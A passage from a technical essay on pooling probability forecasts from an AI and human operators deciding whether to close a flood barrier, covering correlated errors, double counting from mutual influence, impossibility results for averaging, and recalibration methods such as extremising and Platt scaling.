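The model in step 2 matters greatly because the reports alone leave the answer almost completely open. Suppose a flood comes exactly when the surge and the river level, each measured from 0 to 1, add up to more than 1. The two are independent, and every value is equally likely. The AI knows only that the surge is 0.95, so it gives a flood a probability of 0.95. The operators know only that the river is at 0.60, so they give it 0.60. Anyone who understands this setup can add the two numbers and be certain of a flood. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*,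 note that when reports are distributed this way, the only coherent combined probability is 0 or 1.

### Correlated errors

Few owners have seen enough floods to count how often each pair of reports comes up, so a common substitute is a normal model of the log-odds. It treats each report as a target plus an error, where the target is the log-odds that a perfect judge would reach on the available evidence. The errors follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard errors s₁ and s₂ (their typical sizes) and correlation r.

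If the owner has no prior opinion about the target, Bayes' rule centres the estimate on a weighted average of the reported log-odds, with weights w₁ and 1 − w₁. These are the weights that minimise the variance of the average's error, which is

w₁²s₁² + (1 − w₁)²s₂² + 2w₁(1 − w₁)r s₁s₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to w₁ to zero gives

w₁ = (s₂² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂).

If the standard errors are equal, the weights are equal at any correlation below 1, and the result is 0.842, the same as the geometric pool's. Doubling both standard errors doesn't change the result, so the owner needs only their ratio and the correlation. The table gives the results when one source's standard error is 1 and the other's is 2.

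| Correlation | Weight on the better source | Weight on the weaker source | Probability if the AI is better | Probability if the operators are better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.920 | 0.714 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.600 |
| 0.6 | 1.077 | −0.077 | 0.959 | 0.552 |

The barrier closes in every row if the AI is the better source and stays open in every row if the operators are.

These probabilities are calculated from the centre of the estimate. Strictly, the owner should average over the remaining uncertainty about the target, which lowers the first result from 0.920 to about 0.895. A prior opinion about the target counts as a third source. If it is centred on the log-odds of the base rate, with a standard error of 3 and independent errors, the centre of the estimate gives 0.887 instead of 0.920.

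This model suits sources that judge the same evidence imperfectly. For sources with separate evidence, Dawid and colleagues give another normal model, which French had studied at length. Each source sees a signal that tends to be higher before a flood and converts it to a probability by Bayes' rule, starting from a shared prior. Let r be the correlation between the signals once we know whether a flood is coming. If the signals are equally informative, the combined log-odds are the prior log-odds plus 1/(1 + r) times the sum of the two sources' shifts away from the prior. With a prior of 0.10, the barrier's pooled probability is 0.996 at r = 0 and 0.951 at r = 0.5, and it approaches 0.842 as r approaches 1. The correlation therefore determines where the pooled probability should fall between the multiplicative and geometric pools. The powers in Roche's rule can also be interpreted in terms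 of this correlation, with a power of 0.75 corresponding to a correlation of one third.

Correlation also limits how much extra sources can add. Jacobs (1995) shows in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* that a group of dependent experts provides no more information than some smaller or equal number of independent ones. In the error model, ten equally good sources whose errors all have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as about 1.8 independent sources, and no number of them provides more than two would. An owner who runs ten copies of the same AI should expect a similar limit.

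### Why a weight can be negative

With a negative weight, the pooled probability falls when the weaker source raises its probability of a flood, which looks like a mistake. In the table's last row, where the AI is the better source, raising the operators' report from 0.60 to 0.80 would lower the pooled probability from 0.959 to 0.955.

The reason is that the weaker source exaggerates an error that both make. Suppose both rely on a wind forecast that is sometimes wrong. With standard errors of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.6, when the AI's log-odds are too high by 1, the operators' are too high by 1.2 on average. If the operators' log-odds are far below the AI's, the wind forecast has probably lowered both, so the AI's are probably a little too low. Tonight's gap is 2.54, so the correction is 0.077 × 2.54 = 0.20, which raises the AI's log-odds from 2.94 to 3.14.

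At a correlation of 0.5, when the AI's estimate is off by 1, the operators' estimate is off by 1 in the same direction on average. The gap between the two estimates therefore carries no information about the AI's error, so the operators get zero weight. In general, the weaker source's weight turns negative once the correlation exceeds the better source's standard error divided by the weaker source's.

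Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, report that forecasters usually ignore negative weights or set them to zero. They conclude that this isn't optimal but has its merits, because negative weights arise when highly correlated forecasts have similar variances, and estimates of the weights are then very unstable. For example, with a correlation of 0.95 and a standard error of 1 for the AI, the AI's weight is 1.375 and the operators' is −0.375 if the operators' standard error is 1.1. If their standard error is 0.95, the AI's weight is zero. A few dozen floods would not provide enough data to distinguish these cases. For most barriers, setting a negative weight to zero seems the sensible default.

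### Whose prior?

The supra-Bayesian could be an outside analyst, but when the AI does the pooling, it is also one of the sources. There are at least three ways to handle this dual role.

The AI can update on its operators' report. Its prior is its own probability of a flood, 0.95, and the likelihoods used earlier lower it to 0.94. It would leave the barrier open only if it thought a report of 0.60 was more than 4.75 times as likely on a dry night as before a flood. This method relies on both the AI's probability of a flood and its opinion of the people who are supposed to check it. If the AI wrongly believes that they are guessing, it will ignore them even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

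If the operators update on the AI's report instead, their probability of a flood rises from 0.60 to 0.90. They would close the barrier whenever they thought the AI's report was at least 2.7 times as likely before a flood as on a night without one. To judge this, they need to know how the AI behaves on nights that look to them like this one. An update to the AI's software could make that knowledge outdated, and operators who distrust machines in general could discount a very good one.

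A third model, fitted to past nights, can start from the long-run frequency and treat both reports as data. With the figures above, it gives 0.87. Kahn's *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* describes a model of this type, with a prior for the event and measures of each expert's bias, calibration and accuracy, and of the dependence between experts. It leads to a weighted geometric pool. Neither party has to judge the other, and anyone can compare the model's output with what the river did. But the model assumes that tonight resembles the nights in the record, and it can't use anything the two numbers leave out, such as the AI's knowledge that the operators are worried about one particular gauge.

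The third model seems the best of these if the record contains plenty of floods. If it contains only a few, the results depend heavily on assumptions, and Dietrich objects that it isn't clear where these should come from. Suppose the AI's developers think tonight's pair of reports is 60 times as likely before a flood as otherwise, while the operators think it is 20 times as likely. The pooled probability is 0.87 by the developers' figure, which is above the 0.8 threshold, and 0.69 by the operators', which is below it.

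The parties now have to pool two likelihood ratios, which starts a regress. A supra-Bayesian would treat those ratios as evidence too, and would need a prior for what likelihood ratios people give. Bradley remarks that opinions about opinions can be evidence, as can opinions about those, so the method requires "cognitive super-Humans". In practice the owner has to stop the regress at some point and simply choose a prior and a model. The owner also has to choose the weights for a linear pool this way, though that choice is easier to overlook.

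Lindley, commenting on the paper by Dawid and colleagues, raised a difficulty about keeping the prior separate from the likelihoods. Suppose the owner would adopt the AI's 0.95 if that were the only report. That report's likelihood ratio must then be 171 if the owner's prior is 0.10, but 76 if it is 0.20. Lindley found this strange, because statisticians normally fix the likelihoods without looking at the prior. He answered that an owner whose prior has changed because of new information should share that information with the source. Dawid and Mortera replied that the dependence is natural, since someone who already expects a flood should also expect others to predict one. They found it easier to ask directly what one would believe after hearing both reports, and then check whether the answers are coherent.

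Lindley also suggested the shortcut of telling the second source the first source's opinion and adopting the second source's new opinion. For the barrier, this could mean showing the AI the operators' 0.60 and then using the AI's answer of 0.94. Dawid and Mortera pointed out that the second source still needs a rule for combining the two numbers.

### The results against averaging

Averaging is an obvious candidate for what to believe after hearing both reports. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proves that it conflicts with trusting each source separately. No coherent set of credences meets all of these conditions:

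- The owner thinks the AI and the operators might report different probabilities.
- On hearing only the AI's probability, the owner would adopt it.
- On hearing only the operators' probability, the owner would adopt it.
- On hearing both, the owner would adopt a weighted average, with positive weights fixed in advance.

If there are finitely many possible reports, a short argument shows why. Take the highest probability that either source ever reports, say 0.95 from the AI. The owner would adopt 0.95 on hearing the AI alone, so the pooled probability must average 0.95 over all the nights when the AI reports 0.95. On those nights the pool is never above 0.95, and it is below 0.95 whenever the operators report less. The operators must therefore report 0.95 whenever the AI does, and by the same reasoning the AI must report 0.95 whenever they do. Setting those nights aside and repeating the argument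 with the next-highest report shows that the sources agree every night.

Gallow and Bradley prove the result for linear averaging without assuming finitely many reports, by showing that the expected squared difference between the two reports is zero. The finite argument covers more pooling rules, because it requires only that the pool lie strictly between two different reports and equal them when they agree. It therefore also rules out the geometric pool on a yes/no question. Wroński and Gyenis (2024) prove this more general version in *How to serve two epistemic masters*.

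They also find that whether the owner can fully trust one source depends on how extreme the other source's reports are. If the AI's reports range from 0.02 to 0.98 and the operators' from 0.10 to 0.90, an owner who uses such a pool can fully trust the operators but not the AI. When the AI reports 0.98, the pooled probability is always below 0.98. This is a serious drawback if the AI's reports are more extreme because it has better evidence.

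Letting the weights vary with the reports doesn't solve the problem. In Gallow's example, a friend has seen two weather forecasts and remembers only that each gave 1/3 either to rain or to no rain, so each forecaster's probability of rain is 1/3 or 2/3. If the listener trusts each forecaster separately, and adopts any probability on which they agree, then the listener must assign zero probability to their disagreeing. This holds however the listener would respond to a disagreement, so the choice of weights makes no difference.

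Gallow would drop the assumption that the listener fully trusts each source separately. The listener could move only to 5/12 on hearing one forecast of 1/3, and to 1/3 on hearing two, or could rank the forecasters and follow the higher-ranked one whenever they differ. Genest and Schervish's result also depends on dropping this assumption. In their rule, the owner starts from the prior and adds a multiple of the difference between each report and the report the owner expected. If the prior and both expected reports are 0.10 and both multiples are 0.5, the result for the barrier is 0.775, the same as the linear pool. Averaging can therefore agree with Bayes' rule, but only for an owner who would not fully trust both sources.

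The other solution is to count agreement as further evidence. In Gallow's example, if the prior is 1/2 and the forecasters have separate evidence, two reports of 2/3 should lead to 4/5, and the listener can trust both forecasters. Wroński and Gyenis show that upco, which multiplies the odds without correcting for the prior, sometimes allows full trust in both sources. It doesn't if one source reports only 0.7 or 0.8 and the other only 0.6 or 0.9, because a listener who trusts both must have a prior of at least 0.7, and upco treats the prior as 0.5. Correcting for the actual prior removes the problem.

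Even a linear rule can work if it subtracts the prior. Dawid and colleagues give an example by Mark Schervish that translates easily to a drainage pump with an unknown failure rate. The shared prior is equivalent to 10 starts with 1 failure, so everybody begins at 0.10. The AI has records of 10 more starts with 3 failures, which takes it to 4/20 = 0.20. The operators have records of 30 other starts with 9 failures, which takes them to 10/40 = 0.25. All the records together give 13/50 = 0.26, and

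0.4 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26.

The prior has a negative weight because both reports already include it. Dawid and colleagues prove that for two sources that one would trust individually, the weights on the reports and the prior can't all be positive.

Robert Winkler objected that the prior shouldn't matter here. Weather forecasters already know how often it rains, so he would give his own prior no weight and divide all the weight between the forecasters. He has a point when the prior is very weak. If the AI and the operators had records of 1,000 and 3,000 starts, the prior's weight would be only −0.0025. But in that case the two sources would nearly always agree, as the theorem requires. The theorem seems not to apply to the earlier error model, which averages two reports, but only because that model's prior is spread evenly over all possible log-odds and so is not a genuine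 probability distribution. A genuine prior would add a third term.

Averaging does more harm when the sources differ more often. Wroński and Gyenis construct a case in which two sources disagree on 4% of occasions, and an owner who averages them with equal weights can fully trust one and come within 0.002 of fully trusting the other. The harm is much greater for an AI and operators whose probabilities are often as far apart as 0.95 and 0.60.

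Critics of the work of Dawid and colleagues most often objected that it assumes the owner and the sources once had identical beliefs and now differ only in what they have learned. Roger Cooke, who worked with experts' probabilities every day, could not recall a real case where this was plausible. French complained that it makes the parties clones of each other, when some of the largest gains in practice come from combining forecasts based on different physical theories. Bradley also limits his conclusion to sources with different information, and leaves open whether averaging is right for equally able people who have the same evidence.

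Dawid and Mortera reply that recalibration can turn any forecaster into a source of the required kind. If floods follow 80% of the AI's reports of 0.95, the owner can read 0.95 as 0.80, and do the same for every other report from either source. The owner can then adopt either source's corrected probability when it is the only one available, whatever that source initially believed and whether or not it shares its evidence with the other. If the corrected probabilities ever differ, no fixed average of them can match the frequency of floods for every pair of reports.

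## Double counting when the AI has shaped its operators' views

Operators have often seen the AI's forecast before the software asks for theirs, so their forecast may partly reflect the AI's evidence. The multiplicative pool gave 0.996 for the barrier on the assumption that the operators' 0.60 came entirely from a lock-keeper's call that multiplied their odds by 13.5. Suppose instead that the call was vague and only tripled the odds. The operators then move from the prior of 0.10 (odds of 1 to 9) to 0.25 (odds of 1 to 3). After that, they read the AI's 0.95 and report 0.60.

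The AI's evidence still multiplies the odds by 171, so someone with both pieces of evidence would reach odds of 171 × 3 / 9 = 57, a probability of 0.983. The multiplicative pool of the two reports still gives odds of 256.5, which is too high by a factor of 4.5. The AI's forecast had already raised the operators' odds by that factor, from 1/3 to 1.5, so the pool counts the AI's evidence once through the AI's report and again, in part, through the operators' report.

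The error gets worse if the operators learn from the AI correctly. They would then report 0.983 themselves, and the multiplicative pool would give odds of 9,747 to 1.

The barrier should close in all of these cases, but double counting can change the decision in others. Suppose the AI reports 0.60 and the operators have no evidence of their own. They start at 0.10, read the AI's forecast, move halfway towards it and report 0.35. All the evidence supports 0.60, so the barrier should stay open, but the multiplicative pool gives 0.88 and the barrier closes.

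### Averages and the AI's real weight

The AI's influence on its operators distorts the linear and geometric pools too, even though they don't multiply evidence. The table shows the pooled probabilities when the AI reports 0.95, with equal weights in the first two rows.

| Rule | Operators report 0.25, before seeing the AI's forecast | Operators report 0.60, after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.600 | 0.775 |
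| Geometric | 0.716 | 0.842 |
| Multiplicative, prior 0.10 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Under the geometric pool, showing the operators the forecast is enough to close the barrier.

The operators' 0.60 is halfway between their original 0.25 and the AI's 0.95. An equal-weight linear pool therefore gives the AI half the weight directly and another quarter through the operators. In general, if the AI's nominal weight is w and the operators move a fraction m of the way towards it, its effective weight is

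w + (1 − w)m.

The same formula works for the geometric pool if m is measured in log-odds. On that scale, the operators have moved 37% of the way to the AI's probability, so the AI's effective weight is 0.69.

To count the two original opinions equally in a linear pool, an owner would have to give the AI's report zero weight, because the operators have already averaged the two. If the operators had moved more than halfway toward the AI's opinion, the AI's report would need a negative weight.

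In this example, both averages are well below 0.983, so the extra weight happens to improve them by raising them. But it would also raise them if the AI were wrong. If a fault had made the satellite data worthless, the right probability would be 0.25, and the operators' deference would have raised the linear pool from 0.60 to 0.775.

### When the AI has learned from people

The operators can also influence the AI. Suppose the AI reads the control-room log, where the operators have noted the lock-keeper's call. Its factor of 171 then includes the call's factor of 3, and its probability of 0.95 already reflects all the evidence. Multiplying by the factor of 3 behind the operators' 0.25 counts the call twice and gives 0.983. If the AI has read everything the operators know and weighed it well, the owner should use 0.95 and keep the operators' number as a check.

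A log or a market price is easy to remove from the AI's prompt, but the influence of human forecasts in its training data is much harder to remove. Old forecasts contain nothing about tonight's call, so they don't cause this kind of double counting, but the AI can learn from them to make the same mistakes as people.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for shared biases by comparing three language models with the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, across five subject areas. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the models' average errors by subject correlated with the crowd's at 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training data. On later questions the correlation was −0.28. With only five subject areas, neither correlation is statistically significant.

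Jeddi and colleagues (2026) found that more accurate language models tend to agree more with human crowds, as reported in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The models aren't necessarily copying people, because two forecasters who are both close to the truth are also close to each other.

Language models don't necessarily make good use of a human forecast when they see one. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) found that showing a model the outside forecast roughly halves what the model can add to that forecast.

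### Repeated exchanges

If the AI and the operators repeatedly update on each other's reports, they may end up agreeing for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. In a simple model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each party repeatedly replaces its opinion with a fixed weighted average of everyone's opinions. Suppose the operators start at 0.25 and move halfway towards the AI in each round, while the AI starts at 0.95 and moves a tenth of the way towards them. They reach 0.60 and 0.88 after one round, 0.74 and 0.85 after two, and eventually agree on 0.83. If the two rates were swapped, they would agree on 0.37. The evidence supports 0.983 in both cases, but the number they agree on depends on which party gives way more easily.

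Agreement reached this way also looks like confirmation. If the software treated the two final reports of 0.83 as based on separate evidence, the multiplicative pool would give 0.996.

Combining evidence by multiplying causes a different problem. Suppose the AI and the operators each have a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds, so from a prior of 0.10 each reports 0.25. When they exchange reports and correct for the prior, both correctly reach 0.50. If they then exchange reports again and treat the other's 0.50 as new evidence, both reach 0.90 and the barrier closes, although neither has learned anything since the first exchange.

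*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls this failure to allow for repeated information persuasion bias. In its model, people's influence on a group depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. An AI whose forecast appears on every screen in the control room is very well connected. Suppose ten operators each start at 0.25, move halfway towards the AI's 0.95 and report 0.60. In an equal average of all eleven reports, the AI has a nominal weight of 0.09 but an effective weight of 0.55. The average is 0.63, but it would have been 0.31 if the operators had not seen the forecast.

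Treating reports as separate evidence when they share a source is a related mistake called correlation neglect. *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect* (Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg, 2019) models voters who all read the same biased newspaper and also receive private information. The voters then exchange information on social media without allowing for the newspaper's influence on everyone else. Ten operators who have read the same AI forecast are in a similar position.

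Hiding the barrier AI's forecast doesn't prevent double counting if the operators ask a different chatbot. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) that many leading models make highly correlated predictions, which limits the value of consulting several. In Spiro's study, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people.

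Exchanging views can still help. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), different models that had the same information improved their average log score from 0.501 to 0.481 (lower is better) after deliberating. Copies of a single model showed no improvement. The gain was about the same size, but not statistically significant, when each model had different facts, which is where the researchers had expected deliberation to help most. Those facts had not significantly improved the models' initial forecasts, so this was a weak test of whether models can pool evidence by talking.

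### How far do people move?

In the largest of these experiments, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo that had been instructed to follow good forecasting practice. A second group could consult a version instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's average error compared with the control group, by 24% and 28%.

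The results for groups are less clear. The table leaves out a question about Bitcoin's computing power, which many participants seem to have misunderstood. Errors are in standardised units, and lower is better.

| Assistant | Average individual error | Average error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good forecasting practice | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased | 0.47 | 0.28 |

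The biased assistant made individuals more accurate but their median less accurate. One would expect this if everyone picked up the same error, because shared errors don't cancel out. But this result excludes the Bitcoin question, which the researchers decided to leave out after seeing the data. With all six questions, the group with the biased assistant had the most accurate median. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that AI assistance did not consistently harm the crowd's accuracy. They didn't record what people thought before consulting the assistant, so the trial can't show how much anyone's view changed.

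Spiro tried to measure this movement on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. After allowing for the crowd's drift towards the true outcome, Spiro found that the crowd's forecasts had moved about 2% of the way towards those of the language models (95% confidence interval −3% to 7%). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, and it used forecasts from models such as GPT-4o, which nobody could have consulted in early 2023. The crowd also had little reason to defer to the models, because it was much more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model. Operators who know that their AI has the better record would probably move further.

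Even without any influence, people and AIs can make similar errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compares human forecasts with GPT-5's. On 43 social science experiments, their errors had a correlation of 0.22. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation was 0.96. That second figure needs caution because the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.50. Correlations between errors on yes/no questions are also hard to interpret, because each error is a probability minus the same outcome. Two sources that give 0.50 every night have perfectly correlated errors even if they have never communicated. Calculating the correlation separately for nights with and without a flood would be more informative.

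Similar errors matter because the owner often doesn't know exactly how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder consider a person who knows only that the AI's predictions are at least somewhat informative. If the two parties' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the person can adjust their own estimate slightly towards the AI's and be sure of lowering their expected squared error. If the errors are positively correlated, that guarantee requires a more informative AI or a less accurate person. Operators who have already moved towards the AI share more of its errors, which makes it harder for the owner to be sure that pooling their report with the AI's is better than using their report alone.

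Byun and Wilder also tried to make GPT-5's errors less like people's by changing its instructions, for example by asking it to disagree with the obvious view. Only one of 12 attempts made the correlation negative. In that attempt, which used the social science experiments, GPT-5's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined forecast fell from 0.00510 to 0.00490.

### Remedies and their costs

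The simplest remedy is to record the operators' probability before they see the AI's. The multiplicative pool then correctly combines 0.95 and 0.25 to give 0.983. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arrangement in a system made up entirely of AI agents. Each agent does its own research and makes a forecast before a supervising agent sees the results.

The operators' first number will often be less accurate than the one they would give after seeing the AI's forecast. This matters if they have to act on that number alone, but the pool also includes the AI's forecast. More seriously, operators who haven't seen the forecast might miss something it would have prompted them to look for, such as a fault in a gauge. The software could show them the forecast after they have answered and let them revise their answer if they find new evidence. Recording the operators'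 number first also takes time on a busy night, and it doesn't work if they remember the AI's forecast from an hour ago.

Asking for evidence instead of conclusions avoids that last problem. The operators would report the lock-keeper's call, and someone would judge that it triples the odds. Anything already in the AI's data can then be left out. Alur and colleagues found that a supervising agent did worse than a simple average when they asked it to merge the other agents' forecasts directly, because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results by having it identify disagreements and search for evidence to settle them. But people can't always describe their evidence, as with the chick sexers. If the AI judges how much the call matters, the owner also loses the operators' independent judgement of it.

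If the only available report is the influenced one, the owner can try to subtract the influence. Suppose past nights show that operators usually move a fraction m of the way towards the AI in log-odds. Their original log-odds were then

(reported log-odds − m × AI's log-odds) / (1 − m).

With m = 0.37, this recovers the operators' original 0.25. The result is very sensitive to m when the influence is strong. The multiplicative pool of the AI's report and the operators' corrected report is 0.95 if m is 0.5, 0.85 if m is 0.6 and 0.41 if m is 0.7. To estimate m, the owner needs some nights on which the operators answered both before and after seeing the forecast, so this remedy requires using the first one at least occasionally.

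Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed asking people both what they think and what they expect others to say. Suppose many operators forecast tomorrow's water level. All have seen the AI's forecast of 3.4 metres, and each also has a private observation. The observations average 3.0 metres, which is the true level. If each operator gives the AI's forecast and their own observation equal weight, their average forecast is 3.2. Because they know the others have also seen the AI's forecast, they expect the group's average to be closer to it, and their predictions of that average have a mean of 3.3. The 0.1 gap shows the direction in which the shared forecast has shifted their answers. Moving the average forecast 0.1 the other way gives 3.1, which is closer to the truth. This method needs no earlier record of the operators' views, but it doubles the number of questions and requires people to be reasonably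 good at predicting one another. It also needs a fairly large group, and a control room may have only two people at night.

Where none of this is possible, the owner can choose a rule that assumes less about the overlap. Peng and colleagues cite work by Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin on combining forecasts when the dependence between sources is unknown. One fixed rule that Peng and colleagues test raises each source's odds to the power 0.56 before multiplying them, slightly more than the geometric pool's 0.5. For reports of 0.95 and 0.60, it gives 0.867. This is well below the 0.983 that the evidence supports, but the rule limits the error when the operators' report mostly repeats the AI's. In the earlier case where the AI reported 0.60 and the operators had nothing to add, the rule gives 0.47 and leaves the barrier open.

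## Recalibrating before or after pooling

Suppose the AI and its operators are both well calibrated, share a prior of 0.50 and have separate evidence. Each gives a flood a probability of either 0.30 or 0.70, and tonight both say 0.70. As in Dietrich's 70% puzzle, the right probability is then 0.845, but the linear and geometric pools both give 0.70.

| Reports | Share of nights | Linear pool | Frequency of floods |
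|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.70 | 29% | 0.70 | 84.5% |
| One of each | 42% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Both 0.30 | 29% | 0.30 | 15.5% |

The pool is underconfident, because floods are more common than its high probabilities suggest and rarer than its low ones suggest. It still predicts better than either source alone, with a Brier score of 0.193 against 0.210 for each. Recalibration, a correction fitted to past outcomes, would replace 0.70 with 0.845 and 0.30 with 0.155, and would lower the score to 0.181.

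### Why the average is underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any linear pool of calibrated sources is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness if the sources sometimes differ and more than one has positive weight. Lacking sharpness means that the pool's probabilities stay too close to the middle.

The idea of the proof fits in a few lines. Let Y be 1 if a flood comes and 0 if it doesn't, let p₁ and p₂ be the two reports, and let m = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂ be the pool. If the first source is calibrated, Y averages p₁ over the nights when it reports p₁, so over all nights the mean of p₁Y equals the mean of p₁². The same goes for p₂. A calibrated pool would likewise make the mean of mY equal the mean of m². But multiplying out gives

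mean of m(Y − m) = w(1 − w) × mean of (p₁ − p₂)²,

which is positive unless the sources always agree. Since Y and m have the same overall mean, a positive value means that Y tends to exceed the pool when the pool is high and fall short of it when the pool is low. In the example, both sides equal 0.0168.

*Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience* (Allard, Comunian and Renard, 2012) splits the Brier score into three parts. In the example, the uncertainty of the event itself contributes 0.25, the pool's ability to separate flood nights from dry ones subtracts 0.069, and miscalibration adds 0.012. Recalibration can remove only the miscalibration, so it can lower the score by at most 0.012.

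### The corrections

Extremising raises the pooled odds to a power a:

t(p) = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ].

This transformation multiplies the log-odds by a. With a = 2, it turns 0.70 into 0.845. A factor below 1 moves the probability towards 0.50 instead.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, applied the formula to the average probability. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, built a pool whose single parameter multiplies the average log-odds. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, this pool beat several widely used rules. According to the forum post *Aggregating forecasts*, the factor that gave the best Brier score was somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92. Factors in that range would raise the barrier's geometric pool from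 0.842 to between 0.875 and 0.999.

Ranjan and Gneiting's own remedy is the beta-transformed linear pool,

P(A) = H(w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)),

where H(x) is the probability that a beta distribution with parameters α and β puts below x. If both parameters are 1, nothing changes. If both are 2, H(x) = 3x² − 2x³, which turns 0.70 into 0.784 and the barrier's 0.775 into 0.871. Unequal parameters also let the owner correct a pool that runs too high or too low overall. Unlike the geometric pool, this one gives no source a veto. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends it to whole distributions, such as a forecast of tomorrow's water level, and tests it on temperatures in Seattle and on stock returns.

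Platt scaling fits a straight line to the log-odds:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

Platt scaling without the intercept b is exactly extremising, as Alur and colleagues point out. The intercept matters on a river that rarely floods. Suppose the prior is 0.10 and both sources, with separate evidence, report 0.30. Each has found evidence for a flood, so their combined probability should be 0.62. Extremising with a = 2 gives 0.16, because it pushes away from 0.50 when it should push away from the prior. Platt scaling with a = 2 and b = 2.20 gives 0.62. In general, b should be (1 − a) times the prior log-odds. The correct probability here is closer to 0.50 than the average is, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) covers when to make an average less extreme in general.

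Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher report should never get a lower corrected probability. It sorts past reports and fits the step function that never decreases and has the smallest squared error. Suppose floods followed 50% of reports of 0.60, 70% of reports of 0.70 and 65% of reports of 0.80, with equally many of each. The last two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns 0.675 to both. Isotonic regression can fit irregular shapes that a straight line can't, but it needs more data than a straight line does.

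### How much to extremise

The right factor depends on how much evidence the sources share. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that if the sources start from a common prior, averaging their log-odds gives the opinion of an imaginary expert with evidence of average strength. If the sources have separate evidence, the strengths should be added, so the factor for two sources is 2. If they have identical evidence, the average is already right, so the factor is 1.

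In the earlier normal model of sources with correlated signals, n equally good sources need a factor of

a = n / [1 + (n − 1)r],

measured from the prior, where r is again the correlation between their signals. With r = 0.5, the factor is 1.33 for two sources and only 1.82 for ten. The evidence can also overlap in a simpler way. If half of what moved each source from 0.50 to 0.70, in log-odds, is a forecast that both have read, the factor is 1.5 and the answer is 0.78. The barrier would then stay open, whereas with a factor of 2 it would close.

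Extremising is least suitable for a pool whose members repeat one another. Suppose ten copies of the AI read the same satellite data and all report the correct probability, 0.70. An owner who treats them as separate forecasters and applies an extremising factor of 2 gets 0.845 and closes the barrier. The expected Brier score on such nights rises from 0.210 to 0.231. Extremising carries the same risk, to a lesser degree, when operators have moved their forecasts towards the AI's.

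Baron and colleagues give two reasons why averages of human forecasts need extremising: forecasters have separate evidence, and the probability scale is bounded at 0 and 1. To illustrate the second, suppose the evidence supports 0.95, but half the forecasters are too high by 1.5 in log-odds and half are too low by the same amount. They report 0.988 and 0.809, which average to 0.90. Averaging the log-odds would recover 0.95, so the second reason applies mainly to the linear pool.

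They were surprised that extremising also improved the median forecast, which they had expected to be free of this distortion too. They attribute this to forecasters holding back because they know they lack information. If each forecaster holds back by multiplying their log-odds by c, multiplying by 1/c undoes it. The best factor for the median therefore measures the holding back, and the difference between the best factors for the mean and the median measures the noise. This test doesn't work in a control room with two operators on duty, since the median of two numbers is their mean.

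*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) uses a model that averages a quantity closely related to log-odds. In that model, a small amount of extremising is more likely to help than to harm if the sources have different amounts of information. This gives an owner who doesn't know the overlap a reason to choose a factor slightly above 1, but it doesn't justify a factor of 2. The cautious rule that Peng and colleagues tested, which raises each source's odds to the power 0.56, is the geometric pool with a factor of 1.12.

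### Correcting the sources, the pool or both

Suppose the record shows that the AI is overconfident and the operators are underconfident, and that halving the AI's log-odds and doubling the operators' would calibrate both. The table compares tonight's reports with those from a night when the same two numbers are swapped between the AI and the operators.

| | AI 0.95, operators 0.60 | AI 0.60, operators 0.95 |
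|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool of the raw reports | 0.842 | 0.842 |
| Corrected reports (AI, operators) | 0.813, 0.692 | 0.551, 0.997 |
| Geometric pool of the corrected reports | 0.758 | 0.955 |
| The same pool, extremised by 1.5 | 0.847 | 0.990 |

An equal-weight pool gives 0.842 on both nights, so no correction applied afterwards can distinguish them. Yet the second night is far more dangerous, because people who habitually hedge have said 0.95. When sources err in opposite directions, the owner has to correct their probabilities before pooling them.

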